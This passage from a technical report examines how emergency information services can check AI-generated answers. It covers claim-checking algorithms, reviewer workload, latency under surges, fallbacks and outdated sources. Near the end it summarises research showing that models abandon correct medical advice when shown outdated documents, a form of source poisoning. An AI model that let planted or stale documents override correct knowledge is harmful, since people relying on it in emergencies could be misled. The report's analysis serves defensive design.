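Tan and colleagues call the second method retrieval, but it applies a simple cut-off to the same statistics and doesn't search documents. The full check withheld another 24 claims per 100, about half of which were right. Withholding them is worthwhile if releasing a wrong claim does at least twice as much harm as withholding a claim, which seems likely when the wrong claim sends searchers to the wrong place. However, 29% of the released claims were still wrong, so "accepted" can only mean that a claim deserves the coordinator's attention.

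The published algorithm has a more serious problem, which you can see by running it by hand. Let *h* be the share of past cases with the claimed outcome.

1. Look up *h*. If the tables have no entry, label the claim "candidate", meaning uncertain, and leave it to a person.
2. If *h* is below 0.15, treat the claim as an anomaly with severity 1 − *h*/0.15.
3. Otherwise, if the agent's confidence exceeds *h* by more than 0.40, treat the claim as an anomaly with severity (confidence − *h*)/0.40.
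4. Reject the claim if the severity is at least 0.70. If not, accept it if *h* is at least 0.70 and there is no anomaly, flag it for review if *h* is at least 0.50, and label it "candidate" in all other cases.

In the main example, a 72-year-old with dementia is missing from a rural care home, and an agent is 0.85 confident that he is in the mountains. Only 8% of people with dementia in the past cases were in such terrain. The severity is 1 − 0.08/0.15, or 0.47, which is too low for rejection, and *h* is far too low for a flag. The claim should therefore be labelled "candidate", but Tan and colleagues report it as "flag".

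Now suppose that 40% of past cases had the claimed outcome and the agent is just as confident. The claim passes step 2, but the confidence exceeds *h* by 0.45. The severity is 0.45/0.40, or 1.13, and the algorithm rejects it. So it rejects an outcome that happened in 40% of cases and keeps one that happened in 8%. The full pattern at a confidence of 0.85 is stranger still:

| Share of past cases (*h*) | Severity | Decision |
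|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.87 | Reject |
| 0.08 | 0.47 | Candidate |
| 0.16 | 1.73 | Reject |
| 0.40 | 1.13 | Reject |
| 0.46 | no anomaly | Candidate |
| 0.60 | no anomaly | Flag |
| 0.75 | no anomaly | Accept |

The two severity scores use different scales. Step 3's formula applies only to claims with a gap above 0.40, and dividing that gap by 0.40 always gives more than 1, so every overconfident claim is rejected. A rare outcome reaches the 0.70 needed for rejection only if *h* is 0.045 or less. If *h* is between 0.045 and 0.15, the claim is not rejected, however confident the agent is, because step 3 is never applied to it.

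Putting the scores on one scale would remove the odd pattern, but the comparison in step 3 would still be questionable because an agent can have good reason to be more confident than the average case suggests. If a witness saw the man walking uphill an hour ago, 0.85 may be a sensible estimate. The low historical figure would then be a reason to ask about the witness rather than discard the claim.

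It is unclear from the reported results which rule Tan and colleagues ran. For three of the seven sample cases in their appendix, the published algorithm gives a different outcome from the one reported. The rejection rate is 9.9% in their main results but 33.0% in a second breakdown based on 200 scenarios. The share of claims left to a person is 44% in the first and 23% in the second, and they don't explain the difference. They have released their code, so anyone who wants to use the method should test that instead of copying the algorithm from the paper.

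In the main results, 41% of the rejected claims were right, so a coordinator should still be able to see what the check rejected and why.

### How much can reviewers handle?

Sending doubtful answers to a person helps only if someone is free to read them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed 162 people as they checked short AI-generated answers about science articles. Correct judgments took an average of 33.0 seconds with three relevant passages and 45.8 with the full article. At 33 seconds each, checking the 1,350 flagged answers in the example would take about 12 hours.

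In a disaster, many flagged answers would arrive together. If 2,000 questions come in within an hour, the check flags 270 answers. Reading those takes two and a half hours, so the service needs at least three reviewers who do nothing else. It would need many more if they also had to correct the answers. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. At that speed, correcting all 270 answers within the hour would take more than 20 reviewers.

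A growing queue also raises *W*, which is small when a reviewer replies in a minute and large when the wait is half an hour. When the wait is long, the system should stop sending low-risk answers to reviewers and show the source passage instead. It should also sort the queue by the chance of an error times the harm it would cause, so that reviewers see a contradicted answer about an evacuation route before a doubtful one about a car park.

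Reviewers make mistakes too, but some cost models, including the one in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), assume that the human expert is always right. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

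Human review can also work well. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. These two results give a rough range for the 10,000-answer example. If reviewers miss two-thirds of the 400 wrong answers they receive, about 370 wrong answers still reach users, including the 100 that the check missed. If reviewers do as well as those in the speech-recognition case, about 150 wrong answers reach users.

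The cost rule can account for errors that reviewers miss. If they miss a share *m* of the errors, sending an answer to them is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *W*/((1 − *m*)*H*). The threshold triples if reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors.

Emergency reviewers might do better than the doctors, because the system can show them which claim failed and the passage that conflicts with it. But a better display may not help. With the new interface for reviewing AI agents' work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra work, so one click should be enough to reject an answer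 and send the fallback.

Reviewers' beliefs about a system's reliability affect how thoroughly they check its answers. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in short briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a service that uses a second model as its reviewer could easily overstate the reliability of the answers in its instructions.

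### Does a "verified" label make people trust wrong answers?

A service may want to label answers that pass the check "verified". In the example, 100 wrong answers would then carry that label, and most of the evidence suggests that it would make people more likely to believe them.

Irons and colleagues offer the closest comparison. One group saw an explanation and learned that "a different AI" would check each answer. They accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. People who saw source passages accepted 64.7%, and those with the full article accepted 71.5%. The published averages imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers with the AI explanation, 19% with passages and 26% with the article. The researchers had asked the explaining model to justify the answers, so it was a much more lenient checker than a service would choose. But when a checker is lenient,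 people need to notice the errors themselves. The passages also led people to reject more of the right answers, about 16% compared with 2% with the explanation.

Labels without evidence have a smaller effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence indicator. The indicator raised the ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. In earlier interviews, one person took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check again.

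Source links can mislead in the same way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased people's trust even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations.

Marking only the doubtful answers may also lead people to assume that everything else is safe. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey of 1,354 people, labels on AI-generated images made the claims beside them less believable, whether those claims were true or false. Claims with unlabelled images became more believable, including false ones. An evacuation app that puts a warning on one route may falsely reassure people about the other routes.

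Warnings that come with evidence have done better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a display that marks a wrong statement in red and shows the figure that contradicts it. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), the 30 people who saw it rated the wrong statements −2.17 on average, while a group given no explanation rated them +1.63. The display also raised the average rating of correct statements from +1.11 to +2.79. But the researchers set all the marks themselves, so the marks were always right, and the experiment didn't test what happens when a checker misses an error or marks a true statement in red.

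None of these studies tested people under the pressure of an emergency, when they have even less time to look at evidence, but the findings are still good reasons to avoid a general "verified" badge. A short note about what the system compared is more honest and more useful, because users can see which part to rely on and how old the information is. For example, the system could show "Shelter open: county list, 5.30 p.m." next to "Route not confirmed: call the flood line".

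The service should back the note with a record of what it checked and when. *Verified, not generated* (2026) recommends such a record for AI study materials that experts have approved. Students trusted the label on those materials because they knew who had done the checking, and the label would keep its effect for a while even if the checking became careless.

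## Keep the check within the time available

Latency is the time from the user's question to the answer. Suppose it takes *D* seconds to produce the draft, *S* seconds to split it into claims, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ seconds to search for and judge each of the *n* claims. The latency is then:

- in sequence: *D* + *S* + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)
- in parallel: *D* + *S* + the largest of *c*₁ to *c*ₙ

In an invented example, a system takes 6 seconds to draft an answer, 1 second to split it into four claims, and 2 seconds to check each claim. The user waits 15 seconds if the system checks the claims one after another and 9 if it checks them all at once. If a claim fails, the system takes 4 seconds to rewrite the answer and 3 more to split the new text and check its four claims at once, for a total of 16 seconds. If it checked the claims one after another in both rounds, the total would be 28 seconds.

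The parallel formula gives a minimum time, because simultaneous checks can slow each other down. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran two small checkers at once in one machine, each on its own A100 data-centre graphics card. The pair took 1.33 times as long as the formula's minimum.

### Why the average misleads

Parallel checking ends only when the slowest check does. If each of four checks independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Rewriting the answer and repeating all four checks raises the chance of at least one slow check to 34%.

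Suppose a slow check takes 12 seconds instead of 2. Without rewrites, the average wait is then about 10.9 seconds, but most users wait 9 seconds and nearly one in five waits 19. To keep delayed answers to 5%, each check could be slow only 1.3% of the time.

Checks usually share a server, so slow ones are rarely independent and tend to occur together. A quiet day therefore has fewer delayed answers than the formula predicts, while an overloaded server delays nearly all of them. This pattern can be missing from published figures. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives median times because stalls and queueing delays produce large outliers. Medians are sensible for comparing methods, but an emergency service has to plan for the outliers and should set its limits from the slowest 1% or 5% of answers, measured under heavy load.

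### How long real checks take

Chong's completeness check, described earlier, includes a new search and a rewrite. It more than doubled the average time per answer, from 78 to 169 seconds. Chong ran each configuration only once per question and model, and the times are noisy. For example, adding a search feature that makes no model calls appeared to cut one configuration's time from 230 seconds to 175.

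*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster check for an assistant used by Bloomberg's staff. One model call copies relevant passages from the documents, ordinary software confirms that the copied text appears in them, and a second call writes the answer. The first call takes about as long as writing an ordinary answer, and comparing the text takes almost no time. The process added only about 2 seconds because the second call reads just the copied passages. However, the check happens before the answer is written, so nothing checks the answer's wording.

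Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, measured how long it takes to check a single claim. Their assistant, which runs entirely on one desktop computer, listens to a conversation, such as a traffic stop, and compares what people say with official rules. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, timed a small checker that reads whole documents.

| System | Models and hardware | Without check | With check, or check alone |
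|---|---|---|---|
| Chong | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3 through Azure, Llama 3.1 8B as checker; server hardware not stated | 78 s | 169 s |
| Kabra and colleagues | Model used for timing and hardware not stated | about 10 s | about 12 s |
| Forcha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, stored in 4 bits, on an RTX 2070 | – | 1.86 s per claim (median); 90% within 2.53 s |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Small checkers and models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on an A100 | – | 0.05 to 0.2 s per answer |
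| Liu and colleagues (*Fast and Faithful*) | Small long-document checker; hardware not stated | – | 0.016 to 0.067 s per text |

(The last row follows from the published speeds for one text at a time. The paper's headline figure of 2.1 milliseconds is an average over batches of eight.)

None of these systems answers emergency questions. The last two rows also exclude the time for splitting, searching and rewriting, which will usually take longer than a small checker's verdict. Comparing every claim with every passage is also slow. An offline evaluation method in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) takes about 55 seconds per question on recent server graphics cards, about 40 of which are for comparisons with the retrieved passages.

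Primer (2024), which sells AI software to government agencies, says that its first fact-checking prototype took more than a minute and that parallel computing and "inference triage" cut this to 4 seconds. The company doesn't explain the triage or name its hardware, so the figure shows only that a large reduction is plausible.

Phones have less room for parallel work. HandsOnAid already took about 15 seconds to produce an unchecked answer. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a background check on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, slowed the language model by 23–31% and more than doubled the longest pauses between pieces of text. That check tested whether anyone had altered the search index, not whether sources supported an answer, but any checker sharing the processor would also compete with the language model.

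### What a surge does to queues and cost

A single pass needs one model call. In the example, adding the second pass raises the total to six: one call to write the draft, one to split it and four for the verdicts. A rewrite and recheck bring the total to twelve. Using a model to write the search questions would add four more calls per round.

If a quarter of answers need one rewrite, an answer takes 7.5 calls on average. When 2,000 questions arrive in an hour, the service has to make 15,000 calls instead of 2,000. If it can handle only 12,000, it ends the hour with 3,000 calls waiting, and the next person waits 15 minutes before the service starts on their question. People who get no reply will often ask again, which lengthens the queue.

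Delays start well before the service reaches full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one server, random arrivals and random job lengths, the average time to finish a job is the average working time divided by the share of time the server is idle. A check that needs 2 seconds of work takes an average of 4 seconds when the server is busy half the time, 20 seconds at 90% and 40 seconds at 95%. These delays don't appear in tests with one user at a time.

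The model calls themselves are fairly cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking 1,000 claims with GPT-6 Astra at $8.93. At that rate, checking four claims in each of 2,000 answers would cost about $71, plus the cost of splitting the answers into claims and searching for sources. Capacity is the harder problem, because a provider may limit calls per minute and every other agency in the region may be busy at the same time. A service should agree its limits with the model and search providers in advance, and test them at the load it expects in a disaster.

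### Checking less, or checking cheaply first

Checking only dangerous claims, such as routes, doses and deadlines, reduces the number of calls and the chance of a delay. If one of an answer's four claims is dangerous, the number of calls falls from six to three and the chance of a delay from 18.5% to 5%. The usual wait is still 9 seconds if the checks run in parallel, because checking one claim then takes as long as checking four.

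The filter could skip a claim that matters. Forcha and colleagues use a filter that takes about 3 milliseconds to decide whether speech contains a checkable claim. Together with a test for relevant rules, it passed on 112 of 117 claims for checking and stopped all 30 everyday sentences. Four of the five missed claims were about police powers, a subject that the filter's training examples barely covered. An emergency filter could also miss claims about subjects that are rare in its training examples. A claim such as "It accepts pets" may look harmless, but if it is wrong, a shelter could turn away someone who arrives at night with a dog.

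Chong suggests running the completeness check only on answers that are likely to be incomplete, which would save time on average. The check raised scores by 0.65 points on questions that needed exhaustive lists but by only 0.09 on simple ones. However, a mistake in answering a simple question can still be fatal.

Another way to save calls is to use a cheap checker first and send only doubtful claims to a stronger one. Do Rosario and Atef of CustomGPT.ai tested this on 495 human-labelled claims. Their cheap checker was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. They accepted Jev's verdict when it was confident and sent the rest, about a third of the claims, to GPT-6 Astra.

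| Rule | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 23.2% | 18.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 14.1% | 26.6% | $8.93 |
| Astra judges doubtful claims | 19.2% | not reported | $2.92 |
| A claim must pass both | 12.1% | 30.6% | about $5.26 |

The third column and last row are calculated from the published counts, and the paper does not test the rule in the last row. The staged system matched Astra's overall accuracy at a third of the cost but passed more unsupported claims. Sending a random third of cases to Astra worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

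The last row suits dangerous claims better. Jev can reject a claim at once, but only Astra can confirm that a claim is safe to release. This costs less than using Astra for everything and lets fewer errors through, but it raises more false alarms. The paper gives no latencies, so the time saved is unknown. A claim that passes both checkers would wait for each in turn unless they run in parallel.

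Even simpler first checks compare words. The one in *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If a service released only the half of answers that this check rated safest, 14.1% of them would contain unsupported content, compared with 34.9% of all answers in the test. The figure for the safest-rated half was 6.7% for answers to questions, but 53.6% for text written from structured records, which is closer to reading out a shelter list.

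The word check also performed poorly on unfamiliar sources. On a second benchmark, it scored 0.879 at ranking bad answers above good ones, where guessing scores 0.5, but only 0.466 on sources left out of its training. With 100 labelled examples from each new source, the score rose only to 0.675. A county would therefore need examples from its own notices before using such a check to approve answers.

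Running two checkers on every answer makes sense when both finish in a fraction of a second, as they did in the study by Rathmayr and colleagues. They found that sending only uncertain answers to a second small checker lowered F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.026–0.042. Averaging both checkers' scores for every answer raised it from 0.792 to 0.820.

### Other shortcuts

Skipping the check when the writing model is confident is a bad idea for local facts. The tiered retrieval system described earlier sends out confident answers without a search, but a model can be confident and still have no information about today's roads. Forcha and colleagues tested their model on 141 claims, with and without the official rules. It called a true claim false or a false one true 20 times without the rules and 5 times with them.

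Cutting the evidence short can be just as harmful. In *Fast and Faithful*, a checker limited to the first part of long documents caught 6% of the unsupported text, while one given the full documents caught 55%. Stopping the checker's computation early lowered F1 from 95.5% to 92.8% and saved 16 milliseconds on the longest documents, which no user would notice after waiting 6 seconds for a draft.

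Prepared answers are the safest way to save time, provided they match the question. Staff can approve chest-compression steps months ahead, so the system can show them without drafting an answer, splitting it into claims and checking each one. The main danger is a wrong match, such as showing the adult steps to someone asking about a baby. The system should ask for the patient's age first or show both versions with clear headings.

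When hundreds of people ask about the same fast-changing fact, such as whether a shelter is open, the system can check one answer and reuse it until a source changes or a few minutes pass. If 1,000 of the 2,000 questions in the surge fit 20 shared answers, and the system rewrites and rechecks each of these every five minutes, it produces 240 shared answers an hour instead of 1,000 separate ones. The total falls from 15,000 calls to about 9,300, and the queue no longer builds up. However, a mistake in a shared answer reaches everyone who asked, so these answers should go through the strictest checker.

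### Showing text before the check is complete

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. This makes the wait feel shorter, but the user can read "you can reach it by Mill Bridge" several seconds before the check finds that the bridge is closed.

Cloud providers face this choice with filters for banned content. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode that holds back each stretch of text until the filter has scanned it, and an asynchronous mode that sends text while the filter is still scanning. When Microsoft introduced asynchronous filtering in 2023, it warned that users might see some harmful text before the filter flagged it, and it restricted the feature to approved customers.

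An emergency system can hold back one sentence at a time. If the draft has four sentences that each take 1.5 seconds to write, and splitting and checking take 3 seconds per sentence, the first checked sentence appears after 4.5 seconds and the last after 9. The total time is unchanged, but the user can start reading in half the time. The system must keep an instruction and its conditions together, just as when it splits claims, even if they are in separate sentences.

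*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes an even faster method that flags invented names and other details as the model writes them, so the system can stop at once. The method is a proof of concept and would probably miss the error in the flood example, because Mill Bridge is a real bridge.

By the time the system deletes a sentence, the user may have already acted on it by setting off, loosening a tourniquet or reading the advice aloud to someone else. If the system has to withdraw text, it should leave the old sentence visible but crossed out, state the correction above it, and include advice for someone who has already acted: "Mill Bridge is closed. If you have set out, turn back now and call the flood line." The correction should also trigger an alert, because the user may have put the phone away. Staff should write these messages in advance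 for the most dangerous topics. The system should never show unchecked text where no correction could repair the harm.

### When time runs out or the checker is down

CLAIMGATE stays silent or returns "not covered" when it can't complete a check. That is safe for a tool that comments on a conversation, but someone who has asked an emergency service for help needs a reply. The system's behaviour should therefore follow fixed rules:

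1. Set one time limit for the whole answer, starting when the question arrives. Separate limits for each step can add up to a very long wait.
2. Before each step, compare its usual slow time with the time left. With a 12-second limit, a claim that fails after 9 seconds leaves no room for a 7-second rewrite and recheck, so the fallback should appear at once.
3. Treat an unfinished check as a failed one, and apply the same rule for removing the claim.
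4. After several checker failures in a row, stop sending it claims for a minute and go straight to the fallback. Otherwise every user waits the full 12 seconds for nothing, and repeated attempts add to the load.
5. Store the fallback messages somewhere that doesn't depend on the checker, the language model or, for an app, the network. Alert staff when the system starts using them.

For first aid, the system should show the approved steps immediately, before the model writes anything. It can add a checked answer about the particular patient a few seconds later. If the check never finishes, the user already has the essential steps.

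Tan and colleagues' search-and-rescue system falls back to unchecked output, which is easier to defend when a trained coordinator reads it. When the public reads it, we can use the previous section's rule for weighing harms to decide whether to give or withhold an unchecked answer. The next table shows the total harm per 1,000 questions, again assuming that 5% of unchecked answers are wrong. The values for the harm of giving a wrong answer (*H*) and of withholding an answer (*W*) are invented.

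| Question | *H* | *W* | Release unchecked text | Show approved message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can I park at the shelter? | 5 | 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| When does the shelter open? (night, rising water) | 200 | 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| How do I do chest compressions? (approved steps ready) | 1,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| How do I do chest compressions? (no approved steps, busy line) | 1,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

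Unchecked text is acceptable for the parking question, with a plain note that nobody has compared it with the county's latest notices. For the two dangerous questions that have an approved message, that message is far better than unchecked text. The last row is another reason to prepare the steps beforehand.

If the search still works while the checker is down, the system can also show the newest official passage unchanged, with its date, for questions that no prepared message covers. Doing so matters most when conditions change quickly, because the 5% error rate comes from ordinary days and the rate will probably be higher during a flood. Once the checker is back, it should start with the unchecked answers that could do the most harm, so that the service can send corrections while they are still useful.

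## Handle missing, outdated and tampered sources

A check against sources only compares an answer with its source text, so it would have passed the Cal Fire chatbot's outdated containment figure. A more accurate checker would pass it with higher confidence. The release rules and time limits described so far can't correct this error because they rely on the checker's result.

*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four cases. If the model's memory and the retrieved passages are both right, the system can use both. If only one is right, it should follow that one, and if both are wrong, it should refuse to answer. Telling which case applies is harder. A model may have learned enough first aid to contradict an altered burns guideline, but for local facts, evidence that a source is missing, old or false has to come from elsewhere, such as search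 records, dates, signatures or a second publisher.

### When no source answers the question

A search by meaning nearly always returns something. If a county has published nothing about storing insulin at its shelters, the search will still find pages about shelters and pages about medicines, and the model has to detect that none of them answers the question.

Telling a model to answer only from the material it is given, and to admit when that material doesn't cover something, greatly reduces unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions and gave them material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B for 90%. Adding this instruction, in one sentence, cut the rates to 0% and 6%. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person,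 but the effect is too large to be an accident.

Despite the instruction, the models still made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The stricter of two judges found added claims, mostly of this kind, in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. In a flood, "most shelters accept pets" could become "the shelter accepts pets", so a checker should look for dropped qualifiers such as "most" and "may".

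The second check also has to accept honest statements that information is missing. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common automatic score for faithfulness to sources, on 20 answers. It marked down all of them, including five that were clean, partly because it treats "I don't have that information" as a claim the source doesn't support.

Searching again can make a model less likely to report that it lacks the answer, which is a problem if the second check includes another search. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after the searchable collection's cut-off date. On average, the models reported that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of these 300 questions without a search and 56.4% with one. When the models could request up to two more searches, the rate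 fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about the Magma Cube.

In this experiment, the extra passages went to the model that was writing the answer. A second pass can instead give them to a separate checker, and replace a flagged gap with an answer only if a new passage names the same shelter, road or drug as the question. Waiting for better models may not help much, since neither model size nor release date was significantly linked to flagging gaps. One 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions flagged 89.3% of its gaps, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

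Some models answered that the thing in the question did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, a recent addition to the game, one answered that it was not a recognised item and "would provide 0 armor points". This kind of error is the reverse of the false-premise errors described earlier, and it could turn people away from a shelter that opened an hour ago. The answer should read "The county's 5.30 p.m. list doesn't mention a shelter at the library" rather than "There is no shelter at the library".

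A failed search doesn't prove that the corpus lacks the answer. In the Minecraft test, the search missed the target passage for 9% of the answerable questions. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites a 2021 study of one benchmark in which such misses accounted for 50–74% of the questions labelled unanswerable. The system should therefore try a keyword search for the exact name before it reports a gap. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this kind of search on 1,200 questions after removing the passages that answered them. Using only strict keyword search, instead of also searching by meaning, raised refusals from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut wrong, unsupported answers from 12.8% to 8.3%. The paper's explanation is that repeated keyword failures are a clear sign of a gap, whereas a search by meaning keeps finding something related.

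### Several safeguards on one small computer

Gaps in the sources matter most when the network is down and the user can't look anywhere else. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested several safeguards together on a Raspberry Pi 5 with its software cut off from any network. Both work for a company that sells software in this field, but they used open models and released their data.

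The corpus was 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles, and the models were the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each answered 300 questions:

- 100 that the corpus could answer
- 100 on a topic the corpus covered, but with no answer in the related passage
- 100 about seven articles left out of the corpus

The prompt required the model either to answer only from the retrieved passages and cite one of them, or to declare the question unanswerable. In the table, an answer is right if it contains the reference answer, and "wrong" is the share of answers given that do not contain it. The validator and gate, two of the safeguards, are explained below.

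| Model, passages given | Right, of 100 answerable | Unanswerable on a covered topic, declined: model alone → with validator and gate | Wrong: model alone → with validator → with gate too | Median time | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three | 27 | 47% → 89% | 81% → 46% → 43% | 10 s | 77 J |
| 3B, one | 45 | 80% → 84% | 44% → 44% → 42% | 8 s | 62 J |
| 3B, three | 75 | 66% → 72% | 39% → 38% → 37% | 22 s | 174 J |
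| 3B, five | 52 | 68% → 75% | 49% → 49% → 44% | 36 s | 286 J |
| 7B, three | 75 | 71% → 84% | 36% → 29% → 24% | 50 s | 399 J |

(The second column is for the model alone.)

**The search-score gate** withholds an answer if even the best passage is not similar enough to the question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher search score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The gate reached 0.97 when the unanswerable questions came from the missing articles, but only 0.68 when they were on covered topics, because a passage can be on the right subject and score well without containing the answer. The average search score was 0.60 for answerable questions, 0.56 for unanswerable questions on covered topics and 0.44 for questions from the missing articles.

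The gate works best on questions from missing articles, but it also adds least there, because the models alone already declined at least 91% of them. With the 7B model, the published rates imply that the gate stopped eight or nine wrong answers but also withheld seven right ones. By the earlier rule for weighing harms, this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a withheld one.

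**The output validator** is a simple rule that treats a reply as a refusal if it contains a citation but no answer. The smallest model produced 90 such replies. Without the validator, these counted as wrong answers, so only 27 of the model's 140 non-refusals were right, an error rate of 81%. With it, 27 of 50 were right, an error rate of 46%. The drop comes from reclassifying the blank replies, since the same 23 false answers reached the user in both cases. The rule adds almost no overhead and spares people a blank reply.

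**The entailment checker** turned each question and answer into a statement and scored whether any passage implied it. This safeguard is the closest to the checks in earlier sections, but it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64. About a tenth of the right answers scored below 0.001, so keeping 90% of right answers required a threshold near zero, which rejected very little. Added to the other safeguards, the checker raised refusals of unanswerable questions on covered topics by no more than 5 percentage points, reduced right answers by 3 to 7 points, and took another 2.1 to 2.4 seconds with three passages.

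Clumsy conversion explains part of this. For 26–35% of answers, the software fell back on a generic template that the small checker may have handled badly. But many right answers with very low scores did not use the template, so the checker itself probably made mistakes too. Of the 23 answers that the 7B model gave to unanswerable questions on covered topics, 22 matched words in a retrieved passage. A checker that only checks whether an answer is in the source will pass an answer to a different question. It should also receive the user's question and judge whether the passage answers it.

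Time and energy rose with the length of the prompt, because the Pi spent most of its time processing the passages. Giving the 3B model five passages instead of three made it slower and less accurate, even though the search had found the right passage equally often. A second pass on a small device should therefore replace weak passages instead of adding more. The 3B model matched the 7B model using less than half the time and energy, but on a stricter measure that penalises padding, the 7B model led 74 to 31. A 10 watt-hour battery holds 36,000 joules, enough for about 200 answers from the 3B model or 90 from the 7B model if the board uses no power between answers.

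The exact rates may not apply to emergency manuals. Every figure comes from one device, one family of models and one encyclopedia, and nobody rechecked whether another passage in the corpus answered some of the "unanswerable" questions.

### When a source is out of date

An outdated document is more dangerous than a missing one because it gives the model something definite to repeat. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had reversed. They found the medical questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then showed it one document with the old advice. Even with no instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 8B changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and Qwen2.5 7B changed 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge,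 the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a separate test.

This is in tension with Mohammadi's result. Telling a model to rely on its sources stops it from filling gaps, but a similar instruction makes it follow outdated advice. An emergency service still needs the instruction for local facts, so it has to remove outdated documents before they reach the model or the checker.

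The system should tell the checker when a notice stopped applying, in a sentence such as "This notice stopped applying at 4 p.m.", rather than expect it to work that out from two timestamps. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the question was asked. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. If the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

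A new search can easily return the old version of a source. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to any question about the policy. The paper cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of version-related questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

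Re-rankers, models that sort search results by usefulness, don't solve the problem of outdated sources by themselves. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of them on old and new versions of Wikipedia pages, with the date attached to each passage. When a wrong passage ranked above the right one, it was an outdated version at least 84% of the time, though the candidates may have included more old passages than irrelevant ones, which would raise this figure. GPT-4o put the right passage in the top five for 99% of questions that explicitly asked for the latest information, but usually not first. A checker that reads only the top result would therefore often get the old version.

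Always preferring the newest document can also cause errors. In the same study, one method that favours recent passages raised a standard ranking score from 62.4 to 77.8 on changing facts, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on facts that don't change. On a first-aid question, it might rank this morning's news story above the resuscitation guideline. Ahmed and colleagues found that re-ranking by date cut errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but incorrect dates could make it favour outdated evidence.

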